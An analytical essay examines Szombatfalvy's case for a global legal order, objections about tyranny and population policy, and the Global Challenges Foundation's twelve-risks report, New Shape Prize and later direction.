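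A coalition can put pressure on outsiders by taxing or banning their goods, as the ozone treaty did, and a large enough group could cut emissions the same way. This would work less well against nuclear war, since a single armed state outside the coalition could still start one. Szombatfalvy's case for a worldwide authority is therefore stronger for nuclear weapons than for the climate, although states also have the most reason to distrust such an authority on nuclear weapons.

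### The danger of tyranny

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant feared that a single world power would become a despotism. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose their force as a government extends over more territory, and that a "soulless despotism" would eventually collapse into anarchy. He preferred a league of free states that would keep the peace without ruling its members. But he also thought that reason required states to accept common, enforceable laws, as individuals do, and to form a state that would eventually include all peoples. He settled for the league because states would not accept this. Szombatfalvy wanted states to accept common, enforceable laws.

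The economist Bryan Caplan made a more specific objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have often weakened because their subjects and officials could see that people lived better elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours to be compared with and no foreign army to defeat it, so it might last a very long time. Caplan guessed that the chance of such a government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand is 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 percent if only one is left.

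Szombatfalvy's plan would keep the countries and give them voting rules he could defend as well-balanced, but they would no longer have armies. If a faction took over the assembly and the enforcement body, no state could resist by force, and people who fled to another country would still be under the same authority. His decision to admit dictatorships increases this danger, because their representatives would help to control the only army. Biermann raises a related worry. Plans for a world parliament usually assume elected national parliaments and free civil society, and he asks what would happen if very few democracies were left.

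Biermann also warns against the "Captain Kirk fallacy", the assumption that a benevolent, impartial and fully informed governor, like the starship captain in *Star Trek*, will run the planet. He is criticizing supporters of solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by blocking some sunlight, and not plans for a global legal order. Szombatfalvy partly avoids the fallacy, since he expected attempts at abuse and demanded protection against them. But when he lists the advantages of his proposed order, he assumes that the protection works. The foundation later included bad global governance in its own list of global risks.

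Szombatfalvy's test of comparing risks is his best answer to the charge of tyranny, and a fair one, because it leaves the present system in place unless the new one is obviously safer. But the test is hard to carry out. He declined to estimate the probability of a third world war, and Caplan admits his percentages are guesses about a somewhat different arrangement. Szombatfalvy's rule that almost any sacrifice is justified to avoid an irreversible disaster doesn't resolve the problem. A lasting world tyranny would also be such a disaster, so the rule would support both creating the global legal order and preventing it.

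The comparison looks better for a body with narrower powers. The European Union has no army of its own and enforces its binding laws through courts and fines. A climate authority could work the same way, and if it abused its power, states could still refuse to obey. The supranational climate organisation Szombatfalvy hoped for would therefore avoid most of the danger of a common force. That danger is harder to avoid in his solution to war, because it depends on taking armies away from states.

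### Population and the right to have children

Szombatfalvy wanted the public to know that having more than two children "cannot be considered a human right". He regarded rapid population growth as a threat to all of humanity, and therefore not as any country's internal affair. The measures he listed were mild: education, health care, family planning and more jobs for women. He did not call for a legal limit on births, but someone who denies that people have a right to a third child cannot object to such a limit in principle.

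His claim contradicts what governments agreed at the 1994 International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo. According to the UN Population Division, they affirmed that couples and individuals have a basic right to choose "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart, and a right to the information, education and means to do so. They also rejected any form of coercion. The governments shared his wish to slow population growth, and the measures he recommended fit the agreement well, so he could have dropped the claim about rights without changing his programme.

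Whether population growth is a root cause depends on the problem. Szombatfalvy's argument is good where land and water are scarce, as in his example of the divided farm. For the climate, his own table of the richest and poorest countries is evidence against it. Natural growth added 3.6 people a year per 1,000 inhabitants in the rich countries and 22.6 in the poor ones, but emissions per person were 12.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the rich countries and 0.4 in the poor ones. At those rates, each year's growth added about 45 tonnes of yearly emissions per 1,000 people in the rich group and 9 in the poor group.

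Szombatfalvy would answer that the poor will not stay poor, and that the Earth cannot support even its present population at the living standards of rich countries. Some scientists still agree that population size matters. In the University of Gothenburg's *New Sustainable Development Goals needed*, Frank Götmark and other researchers blame humanity's problems mainly on overconsumption and overpopulation, and want the United Nations to adopt a goal of slowing population growth. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* accepts that growth can add to environmental damage, but concludes that a sustainable future depends more on how people behave than on how many there are.

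The UN forecast that Szombatfalvy cited in his book, 9 to 10 billion people for about 2050, is still consistent with the latest UN projections. In those projections, the population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to 8.5 billion in 2030 and passes 10 billion by 2061, according to the campaign group Population Matters' *Reproductive rights and the UN’s 2024 population projections* (2024).

The longer outlook has changed much more. Szombatfalvy warned that the population would double within two generations if it kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations now expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, roughly 50 percent more than the 6.8 billion at the time of his warning. It puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent in its projections a decade earlier.

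World population may peak even sooner. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate that humanity has probably fallen below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman needed to keep a population constant in the long run. They find that fertility has fallen mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among women with less money and schooling, the groups whose large families worried Szombatfalvy most. They project a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to a report by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). The population in 2050 would then be at about the bottom of Szombatfalvy's range.

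Even a very successful birth-control programme would have slowed population growth only modestly over the next few decades. The United Nations expects population momentum to add about 1.4 billion people by 2054, which is 79 percent of the total growth it projects. Because so many people are young, births will exceed deaths for decades even if each couple only replaces itself. Population policy therefore works too slowly to be the main defence against dangers that Szombatfalvy considered urgent.

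Fertility has also fallen without the world authority he thought necessary. Women had 3.31 children on average in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024, and Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* reports that more than two-thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below replacement level. In some countries the number of births is still high enough to make poverty harder to reduce, but national governments can pay for schools and clinics, with foreign aid where they need it.

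Some researchers now worry about a shrinking population instead. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that humanity could shrink so much that it might not survive a threat that a larger population would. In the economic models discussed in *The End of Economic Growth?*, fewer people produce fewer new ideas, and living standards stagnate. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) also describes possible gains, because families with fewer children can save more and more women can take paid work. But it projects that the share of people aged 65 or over in countries with shrinking populations will rise from 17.3 percent in 2025 to 30.9 percent in 2050.

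## The foundation's early aims and its first projects

The foundation adopted most of Szombatfalvy's programme, though its published aims did not include his claim about the right to have children. Its deed sets out its purpose, which the board can change only with a state agency's permission. The deed does not seem to be available online, so the best early evidence of what it requires is a statement the foundation printed in the summary of Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (February 2015).

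### The purpose printed in 2015

According to this statement, the foundation works to raise awareness of the greatest threats to humanity, "in particular climate change, other environmental damage and political violence". It also wants to show how these threats are linked to poverty and rapid population growth. The problems "appear insurmountable without an international body with decision-making mandate", so the foundation looks for ways the United Nations could develop and for new ideas on global governance.

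The three threats are three of Szombatfalvy's four mega-problems, in almost his own words. The foundation mentioned the fourth, poverty, only for its links to the other three, and did the same with population growth, which he had treated as an underlying cause. Leaving poverty off the list suits an organisation concerned mainly with future catastrophes, since poverty came first only in his ranking by present suffering.

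He had named two other causes, excessive sovereignty and a public that misjudges the danger. Raising awareness addresses the public's misjudgement, but the statement doesn't mention sovereignty. The remedy is also milder, because an international body with a mandate to decide need not replace national armies. Strictly speaking, such a body already exists. UN members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions on peace and security, although any of its five permanent members can veto them. The foundation could therefore pursue his global legal order or something much smaller within its stated purpose.

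Much of the foundation's early work was education, which fit Szombatfalvy's view that voters had to understand the risks first. The foundation surveyed attitudes to global risks in several countries in 2014, according to Participedia's *Global Challenges Foundation* (2019), and from 2016 it paid for a course at the Stockholm School of Economics that was meant to reach about 3,000 students over at least ten years. *A Swedish Billionaire Invites Ideas for a New UN* (Nastranis, 2017) reports that before the 2015 Paris climate conference, the foundation worked with a network of 17 leading climate scientists on the Earth Statement, a list of eight things governments needed to commit to. Two larger projects tested the book's ideas.

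### Twelve risks and "infinite impact"

Dennis Pamlin ran the foundation's work on global risks. Stuart Armstrong was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to human survival. In the report's acknowledgements, Pamlin and Armstrong call Szombatfalvy's work the basis for the report and thank him for his guidance. The foundation said the opinions were Pamlin and Armstrong's own. Szombatfalvy may therefore not have agreed with the report where it departs from his book, although he chaired the board that published it.

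To choose the risks, they searched the academic literature for dangers that might end civilisation and compared the results with the priorities of leading organisations. They left out dangers whose impact was too limited, such as tsunamis, and dangers that nobody could do anything about, such as a burst of gamma rays from a nearby star. They also left out problems that other items on the list already covered, such as population growth, which worsens climate change and ecological damage but has no large direct impact.

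In January 2014 they took the list to two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with people from the financial sector in London. The participants removed nothing and added global system collapse, a worldwide economic or social breakdown.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Current risks, which come from economic and technological development | Extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic, global system collapse |
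| Exogenic risks, whose basic probability is beyond human control | Major asteroid impact, super-volcano |
| Emerging risks, from developments that could also reduce other dangers | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, unknown consequences |
| Global policy risk | Future bad global governance |

Pamlin and Armstrong call an impact infinite if all human life ends, or if civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers. An event crosses their separate "infinite impact threshold" if it could start a chain of events leading to collapse and then to one of those endings. A nuclear war, for instance, might leave most people alive but ruin harvests and trade so badly that the survivors could never rebuild. Pamlin and Armstrong thought that none of the twelve risks was likely to have an infinite impact directly, and that for some it was physically impossible.

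Their historical example is the physicist Edward Teller's calculation that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American project to build the bomb, had the idea checked. The resulting paper concluded that Teller was wrong but still called further work "highly desirable". Szombatfalvy had made a similar point about new technology with the story of the ozone layer, though in that case nobody had thought to check for danger.

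The report estimates a 5 percent chance that nuclear war will cross the threshold within 100 years and a 0.005 percent chance that it will have an infinite impact. For extreme climate change, the figures are 5 percent and 0.01 percent over 200 years. For artificial intelligence, the report gives a range of 0 to 10 percent, which suggests that the probability was largely unknown. It describes all the numbers as "placeholder estimates" and sets out plans to improve them with expert surveys, simulations and fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures can combine into a disaster.

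Szombatfalvy had seen little sense in giving a figure for a third world war, so the report went further than he did. Its figure of 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000, gives some support to his judgement that the danger is not negligible, since it is five times his limit of one in 100,000. An infinite impact from an asteroid, at 0.00013 percent, is below that limit, although he set it only for much smaller accidents.

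The authors used "infinite" loosely, for losses so large that governments' usual economic tools give poor guidance. Taken literally, the word would cause the same trouble here as in the book. Nastranis reports that by early 2017 the foundation had a more practical definition, which called a risk catastrophic if it threatened the survival of at least 10 percent of the world's population, then about 750 million people. That number is finite, so it can be weighed against a probability and a cost.

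The report also covered artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones), which went well beyond the four mega-problems. Szombatfalvy had included biological weapons under political violence, and he expected the danger to disappear once states and groups stopped fighting. But an engineered germ could also escape from a peaceful laboratory by accident. Ending war would not prevent that, although a world authority with the power to inspect laboratories might. The authors thought such risks were probably inseparable from rapid technological progress. They also thought the same technologies could help against other dangers, so a simple ban would block those benefits too.

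Future bad global governance was the most awkward addition for Szombatfalvy. The term referred to the danger that a future system of world government might respond to the other risks with destructive policies. He had seen almost no disadvantages in a global legal order, yet his own foundation's report placed misrule at the world level in the same class as nuclear war. He had also proposed comparing the risks of such an order with those of sovereign states, but the report didn't help with this because it gave no probability for bad governance.

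### The New Shape Prize

On 24 November 2016 the foundation offered 5 million US dollars, nearly a tenth of Szombatfalvy's original gift, in a competition to design a system of global governance, which his book had not provided. "We're trying to solve today's problems with yesterday's tools," he said in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016). Anyone could enter, alone or in a group. Entrants had up to 9,250 words to describe a system for making decisions, and the foundation told them not to propose solutions to particular problems.

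The rules, which AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017* reproduces, set seven criteria:

- Decisions must serve the good of all humankind and respect the equal value of all people.
- The system must be able to decide without crippling delays.
- It must have means to ensure that its decisions are carried out.
- It must have enough staff and money, raised fairly.
- It must guarantee international security and protect nations and ethnic groups from attack.
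- It must allow for its own revision.
- It must be open to scrutiny and have safeguards that can cancel decisions outside its mandate.

Most of these come directly from the book. The last requires the protection against abuse that Szombatfalvy had been unable to design himself. He had ruled out plans that required every state to become a democracy, and the rules excluded them too.

The model also had to be feasible in the foreseeable future and acceptable to the major states, which made the task much harder. Those states have the most power to lose to a body that can enforce its decisions, so the more fully a design met the criteria on effectiveness and security, the less likely they were to accept it. The foundation recognised that entrants would have to trade some criteria off against others and promised to judge how well they did so.

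The competition received 2,702 entries from 122 countries. The deadline moved from May to September 2017, and the awards from November 2017 to 29 May 2018. Regional panels read the entries, and a global panel narrowed them to about a hundred and then to 14, according to *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* by Arthur Lyon Dahl, one of the winners. The finalists defended their proposals in private before a jury chaired by Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance, and presented them to an audience of more than 200. The jury included Anote Tong, a former president of Kiribati, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas.

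The jury chose three proposals, and each received $600,000:

- Augusto Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Maja Groff proposed a new UN Charter with a General Assembly elected directly by the world's people, a second chamber for civil society and a standing UN army.
- Natalie Samarasinghe, then head of the United Nations Association in Britain, wanted to bring businesses, campaign groups and young people into the UN's existing decision-making bodies. The UN itself would become a last resort for the gravest problems of security and human rights.
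- Soushiant Zanganehpour, an entrepreneur, proposed using artificial intelligence and other technology to let large numbers of people deliberate and shape global decisions from below.

The new Charter is closest to Szombatfalvy's design, since it has both an assembly and a common force. But direct elections to the assembly fit poorly with rules that accepted dictatorships as members. Samarasinghe's plan requires much less of governments and would probably be easier to start, though it does little to bind a state that refuses to cooperate. Zanganehpour wanted to spread decisions out, whereas Szombatfalvy had wanted to concentrate the most important ones in a single body. The foundation divided the money equally among these three different plans, which avoided endorsing any of them as the answer.

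The awards came to $1.8 million, or 36 percent of the $5 million offered. The rules had promised that the money "will be distributed in its entirety", with at least $1 million for the best entry or entries and possibly smaller awards for good partial solutions. The foundation kept the $1 million promise if all three winners count as the best entries, but the other 11 finalists got no prize money. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament and whose director had been a semi-finalist, pointed out the difference from the original offer. Neither the group nor Dahl gives a reason for it. The foundation may have decided that no entry deserved more, but then it should not have promised to pay out everything.

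In *The Right Question to Save the World?*, Robert Whitfield praised how the foundation had framed the task and judged the entries, but he objected that its list of problems left out accidents with engineered germs, nanotechnology and very powerful artificial intelligence. By his count, only 5 of the 23 threats to human survival that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed in 2002 fitted the foundation's categories. The omission is odd because the foundation's own report had covered these technologies less than two years before the launch. For the prize, the foundation had gone back to the list in Szombatfalvy's book. The omission did limited damage because entrants also had to explain how their model would deal with emerging risks.

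Kyle Evanoff of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubted that an essay contest could find the best design. His *Rise of the Prize* compares the contest with the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spaceship to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Anyone could see whether a team had succeeded, but even expert judges can easily misjudge an untested plan for world government and may give the award to the wrong entry. This objection is hard to answer because no one can try out a world authority before creating it, though some parts, such as a voting rule or a method of public deliberation, could be tested on a smaller scale.

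In June 2018 the foundation set up five international working groups to refine and add to the ideas from the competition, which Ivanova said had "unleashed the creativity of thousands of people". The groups had four months to develop models to present that November at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on international cooperation (Paris Peace Forum, 2018). This further work suggests that the prize had produced useful parts but not the complete design Szombatfalvy was looking for.

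### How far the foundation still follows him

For some years the foundation followed Szombatfalvy's book closely. In a later description of its work, which Fundit's *Global Challenges Foundation* reproduces, it named climate change, other environmental damage and weapons of mass destruction as the main risks, and said that population growth, extreme poverty and politically motivated violence made them worse. The foundation took all six from Szombatfalvy, although he had counted poverty and political violence among the main problems.

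The 2026 edition of the foundation's report on catastrophic risks covers climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, artificial intelligence in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. Climate change is also one of Szombatfalvy's four mega-problems. Biodiversity is part of what he called "other environmental damage", and weapons of mass destruction and military uses of artificial intelligence belong to political violence as he defined it. Poverty is no longer a separate subject. Asteroids are not among the mega-problems, all of which people cause or could end, but they were among the twelve risks of 2015.

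The foundation's proposed remedy has changed more than its list of dangers. Its current *About* page still promotes "improved global decision-making models", a phrase that recalls the prize, and describes its mission as helping to bring about the changes needed in global governance. The page does not include the claim that the problems look insurmountable without a body empowered to decide. In *Forward*, the foreword to the new report, Jens Orback, a former Swedish government minister who used to run the foundation, argues for a rules-based order and a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Orback, 2026). He also wants to adapt the existing system of cooperation between states. Szombatfalvy, by contrast, considered treaties too weak for such dangers.

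The people who run the foundation have ties to both its founder and the prize. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Organisation* page lists Magnus Angenfelt, who ranked Szombatfalvy among the world's best investors, as a board member and Samarasinghe as a senior adviser. Anja Olin Pape led the foundation's work on UN reform before she became executive director in July 2026. The foundation reported that she promised to continue "in his spirit" and spoke of stronger cooperation, common rules and institutions able to manage risks that no country can handle alone. Neither she nor Orback called for states to give up their armies, which Szombatfalvy's solution to war required.
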